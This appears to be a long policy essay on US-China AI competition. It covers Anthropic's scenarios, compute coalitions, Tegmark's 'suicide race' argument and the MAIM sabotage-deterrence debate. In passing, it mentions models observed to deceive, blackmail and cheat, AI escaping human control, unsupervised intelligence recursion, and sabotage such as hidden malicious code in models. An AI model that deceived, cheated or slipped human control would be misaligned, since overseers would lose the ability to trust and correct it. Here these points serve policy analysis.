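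### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American lab releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and army, and by selling cheap, good-enough systems to the rest of the world.

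A lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible, but only without leaks. By Parrack's estimate of research speeds, a seven-month lead would grow past 12 months in about half a year and past 24 months in about 19 months, in the middle of 2028. The actual lead has grown far more slowly.

In his June essay, Amodei compares a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is a year longer than the top of Anthropic's range, so even a two-year lead might not be enough for what he has in mind.

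Anthropic argues that the lead would last because a compute advantage compounds, first into better algorithms and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". The first step is reasonable, but how long the lead lasts also depends on preventing theft of the finished models.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It calls intelligence the most important front, but not sufficient. In the second scenario, for example, China does well because it makes better use of slightly worse models.

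It is hard to believe both that the lead compounds and that there is no finish line. If each advance makes the next one easier for the leader, the follower may at some point lose any realistic chance of catching up. This is the runaway advantage that Amodei fears China could gain. Anthropic could reply that the leader would still have to protect its secrets and put its models to use. If so, the lead is less durable than a compounding lead would be, and the United States has less reason to treat the next two years as decisive.

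A reviewer in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being dogmatic and unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic's choice of scenarios partly supports this criticism. It describes one scenario where Washington acts and gets a large lead, and another where Washington doesn't act and gets a small lead. It doesn't include one where Washington acts and Chinese chipmakers succeed anyway, although Rhodium Group's forecast does. It also leaves out scenarios where the United States gets its large lead and China responds with force, or where an American lab loses control of its own AI.

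Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Anthropic's policy work as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position with a story about safety. The company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but this does not make its argument wrong. Amodei has also asked for binding rules that would cost Anthropic money, including a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

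### A sprint, a deterrent or a bargaining position

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and help exporting American AI, but not for a sprint or a national project. Amodei's 2024 entente was closer to a sprint in its aim, because he wanted the coalition to scale quickly and become militarily superior, perhaps permanently. But he expected private companies to do most of the building.

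Anthropic suggests that an overwhelming American lead in AI would also deter aggression. It could plausibly deter an attack on Taiwan, for example, if better AI gave the defenders better drones and cyberdefences. But a deterrent works by making a rival worse off if it attacks than if it doesn't. The coalition would withhold chips from China and try to outgrow it whether or not it attacked, so China would gain little from restraint unless somebody promised it something in return.

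Anthropic would also use the lead as a bargaining position. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and claims that the prospects for such talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". There are good arguments for this. A country far ahead can more safely give something up, and one far behind has more to gain from an agreement. Anthropic also points out that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate and pushes companies to release models before testing them properly.

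Anthropic gives no historical example of productive talks from a large lead, and in the best-known case from the nuclear age, such talks failed. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One case doesn't settle whether a large lead helps negotiations, but it shows how a weaker country may prefer catching up to signing an agreement that would keep it weak.

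A lead also cannot serve all these purposes at once. Suppose American labs are 18 months ahead and spend 12 of those months on safety. They then have a six-month lead for deterring China or bargaining with it. If they keep the full 18 months for military superiority, they cannot use any of that time for safety. Amodei and Anthropic want the lead to provide safety, military strength and influence over China, but they do not say how much of the lead each purpose would need.

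Their stronger argument is that Chinese labs would be more careless with a lead than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures measure how well the labs prevent misuse. They are much weaker evidence about whether either country's labs could control a superintelligence, and failing to control one is the danger that grows most with a lead.

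### Carnegie's compute coalition

Anthropic is mainly concerned with who has the best models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, at the Carnegie Endowment, start with the location of data centres. They argue that the United States cannot build all its AI infrastructure at home, because it is running short of electricity and voters are turning against new data centres. Some customers also need computing nearby, because local privacy laws require it or because a delay of a fraction of a second matters, as it does for industrial robots.

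Their main evidence is a financial model of what a 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost to build and run in each of ten countries, how long it would take to open, and what it would earn over 12 years. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and a year's delay would cost more than any other change they consider except a longer delay.

| Change to an American data centre | Loss in lifetime value |
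|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A full data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay loses far less than a year's revenue. The delay mostly postpones the income, which makes it worth less to investors. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy stress that the data are largely public, that the assumptions are open to dispute, and that the trends matter more than any single figure. Opening early may be worth even more to a company that develops its own AI, because the company could use the chips to build a better model sooner.

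In the model, the United Arab Emirates and the United States rank highest and Germany lowest. An American project takes about two years from approval to first operation. If it took three, the United States would fall behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Allies can therefore compete by approving projects and connecting them to the grid faster, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think most subsidies would waste public money. They suggest charging developers for their place in the queue, since developers reportedly drop about two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay. They also want data centres to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. If data centres did this 1% of the time, American and European grids could support another 110 gigawatts of data centres.

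The allies could also make up for America's disadvantage in electricity. In 2024 China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States, while the United States, its major allies and India together generated nearly three times as much as the United States alone. The Gulf states build quickly, but they generate much less, have close ties to Beijing, and are within reach of Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026.

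The coalition in this plan is a loose network with no formal organisation. Members would speed up each other's investments, recognise each other's safety tests, and work together on critical minerals, where China dominates processing. Governments might also give members better access to chips, as the Biden administration tried to do with a tiered export rule, though this time they could negotiate the tiers with allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want "a shift in relative progress" towards democracies, not faster AI development overall, and write that democracies need to stay ahead but do not need a monopoly. This is further from a sprint than anything Amodei proposed in 2024. But if every ally builds faster and China does not slow down, the world still gets more compute sooner.

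### Who owns the chips and who decides

A coalition's compute would mostly belong to American companies, not to the coalition itself. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at 5%, against about 75% for the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world total. Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control of it either. If Microsoft builds one in Kenya, Microsoft still sets the terms on which it runs.

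The host country gains some influence. It can tax the data centre, inspect it, make the operator work with local firms, and threaten to shut it down. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare this to the power of oil producers, and think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by taking that compute offline. But the host does not control the models, which soon fall behind if the owner stops updating them.

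Allies also control parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace, including Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, so they can make it hard for Washington to build a lead without them. That gives them leverage over export controls but no vote on what an American company trains or what the Pentagon does with it, and none of these proposals would give them one. Under Amodei's proposal, each state would keep full control of its own affairs, so in practice the United States would control the best models.

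Washington showed in June 2026 how it might use that power. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable's public launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The order denied other democracies Anthropic's best models in the same month that Amodei proposed sharing AI's benefits among democracies.

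A supporter of the coalition could say that this is why allies need agreed rules. A treaty that guaranteed access would be worth a lot to them, but it would take away Washington's freedom to act quickly when a new model looked dangerous. The United States has little need to make that concession while it is so far ahead. Brookings notes that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, a sum that no group of middle powers could match.

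Some countries might prefer to build their own alternative. The Paris Peace Forum thinks a group of "AI bridge powers" could develop competitive models if they pooled their compute, data and researchers. Others may stay out because they do not want to choose sides. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says that this American supply chain initiative's approach to China is likely to affect which allies join, and that Trump's officials disagree about what that approach should be.

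In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to leaving China out, because an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI would harm countries inside and outside the coalition. Inspectors would need to see what happens in countries the coalition does not trust, and those countries are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification now, and points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as a system designed for rivals as well as friends.

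That treaty is more like the entente than Ryan suggests. Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology, while five countries kept theirs. But the Soviet Union, one of the five, helped draft it, whereas Amodei's coalition would set its rules first and invite China later. He could answer that some group has to write the first rules, and that democracies can agree on safety tests much faster than the United Nations can.

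### What restrains the leader at home

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and asks why anyone should trust the current American government with this much power. Amodei partly agrees. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize power, ahead of AI companies like his own. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an unlawful order, but a government with a drone army might need only a handful of people to operate it.

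His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That excludes mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In June he made more specific proposals. Courts or a legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and Congress would ban their domestic use. The government could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies and analyse it. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

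These limits do not exist yet, and Anthropic's attempt to impose some has gone badly. The Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, though a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation.

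The timing matters because Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years, so the American government could gain the lead before the limits are in place. Amodei might reply that an American government has elections, courts and a free press, and the Chinese government does not. That supports preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does little to justify hurrying towards it before Congress has acted.

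### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also leads research on AI safety, thinks the whole strategy rests on a delusion. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He puts the race to AGI in the second group because he expects engineers to build AGI before they learn how to control it. If the democracies scaled quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners.

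Tegmark argues that the usual training teaches models not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. Researchers know even less about controlling systems that combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says a company that claims to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race, it would much rather have its competitor's AGI under control.

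He would replace the entente with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific tasks. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and keep AGI off the market until a developer could put a number on the risk and show it was low enough. Once the United States and China had both done this, they would have a common interest in pressing everyone else to follow.

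Amodei accepts that AI could escape human control but denies that first principles show this to be inevitable or even probable. He thinks people who predict disaster on theoretical grounds treat a vague argument about incentives as proof. He reports that models are psychologically complicated, with many humanlike traits learned from human writing, and that they do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He also concedes that developers have seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. His argument is a serious answer to the claim that nobody could win the race, but it leaves a real chance that AI would escape human control and nobody would win.

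People also disagree about whether losing control of AI is more likely than lasting authoritarian rule, as a reader who replied to Tegmark's essay pointed out. Someone who thinks doing nothing would probably lead to a permanent dictatorship may accept a considerable risk from AI to prevent it. Tegmark thinks the race itself would probably end with a machine as the dictator.

The two men also differ over how long the control problem will take to solve. Tegmark would happily wait another couple of decades for AGI. A buffer of 12 to 24 months could be decisive if engineers need one more year of careful work, but it is almost useless if they need decades. Amodei's 2026 version of the plan partly answers Tegmark because it sets some time aside, but it only works if the problem is fairly close to a solution.

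Tegmark's alternative has become harder to carry out since 2024. Labs now speed up their own research with the coding agents they sell to customers, so a regulator would struggle to say where tool AI ends and AGI begins. The alternative also depends on both governments recognising that AGI would endanger them. Amodei doubts that they would hold back from something worth trillions of dollars a year, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement to do so.

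### Bauschard's missing links

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei does not explain how a lead in AI would turn into domination. A country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while its rival has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard asks which capability the lead is in, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

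Anthropic's four fronts are a partial answer, since they include adoption and exports as well as models. Amodei's answer is more ambitious. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, who could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. In that scenario, a large enough lead in intelligence would become a lead in everything else. But Bauschard points out that drones also need minerals, components, factories and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing.

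Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself, warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but assuming that it would stay under the state's control when he writes about China. This is not quite fair, because in a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they kept control they could dominate democracies militarily. On this argument, a Chinese lead is bad either way. But American projects also risk losing control, and Amodei's answer is that American companies are more careful.

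Bauschard ends by asking how China would respond to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's own essays would give Chinese planners reasons to worry, because he doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with much better AI. The rival's AI might find the country's submarines or attack the satellites that warn it of a launch, and Chinese submarines and satellites would be just as exposed to an American AI. Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising and wants a large lead to avoid one, while Bauschard thinks a large American lead could make China believe it had one last chance to act.

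## Would China sabotage a visible sprint?

China would very probably spy on an American sprint and try to hack it, but it is much less likely to fire missiles at American data centres. Covert attacks that could delay the United States by months fall between these extremes. Analysts disagree about whether China would risk such attacks and whether Washington would slow down if it did. The debate is mostly about *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

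### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would have reason to fear an American sprint however it ended. If the sprint succeeded, the United States might soon have weapons that China could not counter, and perhaps a way around China's nuclear deterrent. If the developers lost control of their AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China would therefore want to stop the sprint whichever outcome seemed more likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not remove this fear. They doubt, for example, that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

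China could begin with espionage to learn how far the project had got. It could then secretly degrade a training run, so that the model turned out badly and nobody knew why. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, physical strikes on them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such attacks to deter a sprint, and they think the threat already exists, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal.

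Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works differently from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, the rival sabotages the project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and it can stay anonymous and still stop the project. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who pointed out in an earlier critique that attacks on AI projects may be hard to trace.

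If left unmanaged, the threat of sabotage could make states strike early out of panic. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, and to keep discussing where the limits are. They want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they warn against fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They also propose verification, such as tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. They hope deterrence will hold for some years, until verification can largely replace it.

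### Deterring a sprint while buying the chips for one

Under the same proposal, the United States would keep tight control of advanced chips, including those that might reach China, and make more of them at home. Both measures would widen America's compute lead and so shorten its breakout time. Beijing would see the United States warning everyone against a sprint while building up the compute needed for one.

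Hendrycks and colleagues reconcile these aims by giving each a separate purpose. Chip controls should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Domestic factories should strengthen the American economy and armed forces, and protect them if a war cut off Taiwan's chips. Deterrence should stop any state from using its capacity to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line fits this scheme because it limits what a state does with its chips, not how many it has. They would forbid an intelligence recursion, in which AI does research and development entirely on its own, but would allow the AI-assisted research that labs do now.

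This is consistent in principle, but it relies on China trusting a distinction it can't check. A company can move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers without changing anything visible by satellite. Whatever the purpose of the controls, they leave Chinese firms with about an eighth of the compute. The two halves of the proposal would fit together much better if inspections came before the chip build-up, but American companies have already started the build-up.

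### Delaney's three claims

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | about 60% |

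Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM accurately describes the world and slows AI development by six months or more.

The chance of serious sabotage is higher because it depends only on the first two claims, whose probabilities multiply to 42%. That consists of a 25% chance that the United States backs down and a 17% chance that it carries on under attack, which is the most likely route to a war. These are one researcher's judgements, and the claims are not fully independent. Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. The 42% also excludes smaller attacks, so the chance of any sabotage must be higher.

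If Chinese labs kept working in the meantime, a six-month delay would use up most of the American capability lead.

### What Chinese leaders may believe

Delaney's first claim is about China's expectations, which could be wrong in either direction. China's main reason to feel safe is its nuclear weapons, since even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them. Cyberweapons may also be less dangerous than people fear. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, although Russia had good reason to try in Ukraine.

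There is little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and much of it comes from American analysts. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Jacob Stokes is less definite in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that it is a messy mix of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide AI work there as it does in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

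China is less likely to sabotage an American sprint if its lack of interest in building superintelligence comes from doubt that the sprint would succeed. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But China could also stay out of the race because it lacks chips, and still fear the country that is winning. Chan's testimony doesn't distinguish between these cases.

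Chinese texts about AI risk tend to treat it as a shared problem. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University writes that China and the United States both have a responsibility to reduce the risks. It worries about AI-assisted hacking between powers that already deeply mistrust each other. This concern differs from a fear of American domination, and a university centre does not speak for the Politburo.

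Public statements would be poor evidence of military planning, because a government considering sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet. But if China were ready to attack an American sprint and had not made this clear to Washington, the United States could sprint without knowing the danger and provoke an attack that a warning might have prevented. China may now have a way to send such a warning. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

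Hendrycks and Khoja think the security services will understand the stakes whatever politicians say in public, and they assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. Security services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI labs or prepare cyberattacks on its data centres, so both are very likely. The argument is weaker support for expecting an actual attack, because Xi and a few others would make that decision, and they might not believe their analysts.

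If they did believe them, American reassurance would have to be unusually strong. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's rules that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Washington would probably not want to accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would have to trust Washington's word that the rule existed.

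### Recognising a sprint from outside

The most detailed objection to MAIM is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold argues that each country has to follow the other's progress closely enough to know when to act. A country may miss the signs and let its rival win, or it may mistake ordinary activity for a sprint and attack without cause. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

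False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real sprints are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance an American lab is secretly running a full recursion, and that Chinese intelligence would detect a real one 90% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time. An alarm would then be correct in only about a third of cases (0.045 out of 0.14), so a leader who acted on every alarm would attack by mistake more often than not.

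Chips, data centres and power lines are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials were surprised by how much the company had done with modest resources. Arnold thinks a breakthrough like this could bring a country close to superintelligence without any visible change in its data centres.

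Watching the United States is probably easier than watching China. American labs have lax security, and Arnold notes that Chinese firms have close ties to a state that can monitor its own citizens far more freely. American companies also publish a good deal about their progress, including OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. But even full access might not show whether a sprint is under way. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and still could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up, and Chinese spies would have only stolen fragments to work from. Washington has also started calling all AI "Super Intelligence," so its use of the term would not help Chinese analysts identify signs of actual superintelligence.

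More spying could give a country a clearer view of its rival's progress, but Arnold points out that the same agents who watch for a sprint can also steal the results. The target can't tell which they came to do. It may respond by tightening its security or by spreading false information to look less advanced than it is, and either would make the other side more anxious.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years. Several months would probably be enough for a cyberattack that China had prepared in advance, if it noticed the recursion near the start. But slow progress is a problem for MAIM too, because a rival that is catching up or copying the leader has less to fear and less reason to attack.

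Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that the race to superintelligence itself creates these dangers, and that their proposal would reduce them by opening projects to inspection. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world would be calm without MAIM, but it doesn't show that MAIM already prevents conflict, because the inspections that would make it stable don't exist yet.

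### The missing red line

AI research becomes more automated a little at a time, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event that everyone can recognise. Delaney describes how the United States could use "salami-slicing tactics", adding a few more chips and doing slightly larger training runs each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where it is unclear what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still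 restrains Russia.

These examples are less helpful than they look. A pilot who enters Estonian airspace or a hacker who cuts off a city's power knows that he is doing something provocative. The staff of an American lab who let their agents run a few more experiments without supervision may think they are doing routine work. Ambiguity deters people who know roughly where the danger begins, but it does much less to restrain a company that does not think of itself as a combatant, or a government that isn't closely following what the company does.

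The stronger part of the reply is that a small attack can show what China will not tolerate. China might first disrupt one training run, then wait to see whether the United States changed course. Delaney agrees that such gradual steps would leave time for negotiation. But the attack would work as a warning only if the United States knew who was responsible and why. Covert sabotage is safer for China because it is anonymous, which also makes it a poor warning. Training runs can also fail for ordinary reasons, so the United States might not realize it had been attacked.

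### How much damage six months requires

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is very exposed. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The labs are poorly protected against well-resourced spies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could defend all this only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on the race.

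Critics answer that the developer could spread its work over many sites. Delaney mentions hardened underground data centres and distributed training, in which computers in separate places train one model.

A rough calculation supports the critics, at least about sabotage that works by disabling chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, China would have to disable three quarters of a lab's research chips for a year to halve its progress and set it back six months. The lab could also respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. If it had been using 64% of its compute for research, like the AI Futures Project's example company, and moved every surviving chip to research, China would have to disable 84% of all the lab's chips to have the same effect. China would also have to do this to every other American lab close behind.

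Precisely targeted sabotage might do more damage with less effort. Losing one large cluster halfway through a training run could hurt a lab more than losing the same number of chips scattered over many sites. Delaney also suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then be afraid to use the model for anything important. If generals could not trust military AI, the United States would lose any advantage that depends on it, even with all its chips still working.

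So dispersal protects the United States from bombs better than from infiltration. It also takes years, and China might see it as preparation for a sprint and act before it is finished.

### The risk of war

China would also have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity: hacking, anonymous sabotage and assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles, and nuclear weapons. Delaney expects China's willingness to fall steeply as the severity rises. States already hack one another routinely, but a missile strike on a civilian data centre in the United States would be far outside current norms, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars.

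A Chinese missile strike on American data centres could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. The Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States, such as the DF-41, can also carry nuclear warheads, and according to Delaney, China doesn't seem able to launch one in a way that would let Washington know it was conventional. An American president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether the attack was nuclear. Even a limited strike could look like the beginning of a general war, because data centres support the economy and the armed forces. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could set American AI back by years by damaging electronics across the continent, but it would amount to a nuclear attack on the United States.

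Exchanges of limited sabotage would also favour the side with more chips. If the United States had 80 units of compute and China had 10, and each destroyed 8 of the other's, the American advantage would rise from 8 to 1 to 36 to 1. This gives China a reason to avoid an open exchange, though it doesn't settle how the size of the lead affects China's overall incentive to attack.

Instead of sabotaging a sprint, China could keep following closely and try to steal the finished model. Better American security would make theft harder and so remove one of China's reasons to wait. Other countries may not have the option of following and stealing. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks Russia could have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Delaney also expects that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and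 China were already fighting over Taiwan.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They write that a state could consider such a bid an act of war. A frightened government might well reason this way, but the argument would greatly broaden the meaning of self-defence, since a training run is not an attack. It would also give any state that had fallen behind a justification for striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand superintelligence better, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

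### Whether Washington would stop

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a sprint. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its programme ends up roughly where it would be if its rival had destroyed it. It might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose sabotage would stop a sprint with probability *q*, that a successful sprint is worth *V* to the United States, and that being attacked costs it *C* on top of the loss of the project. Setting the value of giving up at zero, a sprint pays if

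(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*

If *C* is zero, the sprint is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work, which is the RAND objection. If sabotage works 80% of the time, *C* must exceed a fifth of *V* to deter the sprint. For a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage, a fifth of *V* is far more than the loss from a few ruined training runs.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in effect that *C* would be large. The rival would keep escalating, the sprinter would have to pay for fortifications, and the sprinter's refusal to negotiate would convince everyone of its hostile intentions. They also argue that the threat is useful even if the sprint goes ahead, because it could steer the sprinter away from the riskiest methods. A country that respects their red line gives up full recursion but can keep its commercial AI industry, so it loses much less than the RAND commentary supposes. But the largest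 part of *C* is the danger of war, which China would share, so Washington might not believe the threat.

Delaney still thinks the United States would more likely than not back down. American voters care little about gaining a decisive strategic advantage and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. The government could save face by saying it was slowing down for its own safety reasons. China might also offer to limit its own AI development in return, which would matter a lot because the United States would be unlikely to stop while China was attacking American labs and racing ahead. But hawks could portray any concession as weakness, and American officials might think China was bluffing, since it has a long record of issuing "final warnings" with no consequences.

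### Vulnerable or hardened data centres

Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller focuses on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It proposes making the American AI industry tough enough to survive an attack and keep working, because a rival has less reason to attack something it can't disable.

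MAIM requires nearly the opposite, because each side must be able to stop the other. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places and deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and disable the project by hacking instead of bombing. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres, invest in distributed training, and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

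The choice between them depends largely on what superintelligence would do. If it brings large but bearable advantages, China can live with an American industry it cannot disable, and resilience makes both countries safer. If the advantage is decisive, hardening removes China's last means of protecting itself. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would then invite the attack it aims to prevent, and the danger would be greatest during construction.

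Delaney compares three possible outcomes to judge whether MAIM is desirable at all. Sabotage might escalate into nuclear war. It might lead both countries to slow down together, which would give researchers more time to learn to control AI. Or China might not interfere, and the United States would reach superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks the control problem is almost hopeless without a long delay could accept some risk of strikes to get that delay. Someone who expects the problem to be solved anyway, or who thinks a nuclear winter would ruin the long-term future, would not. Some measures are useful in every case, including verification research and better government monitoring of domestic AI research.

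### Stokes and American strikes on China

Stokes's report for CNAS considers the reverse situation, in which China is about to reach AGI first. It assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists. A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also discusses bombing Chinese data centres, including before China has finished building its AGI. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

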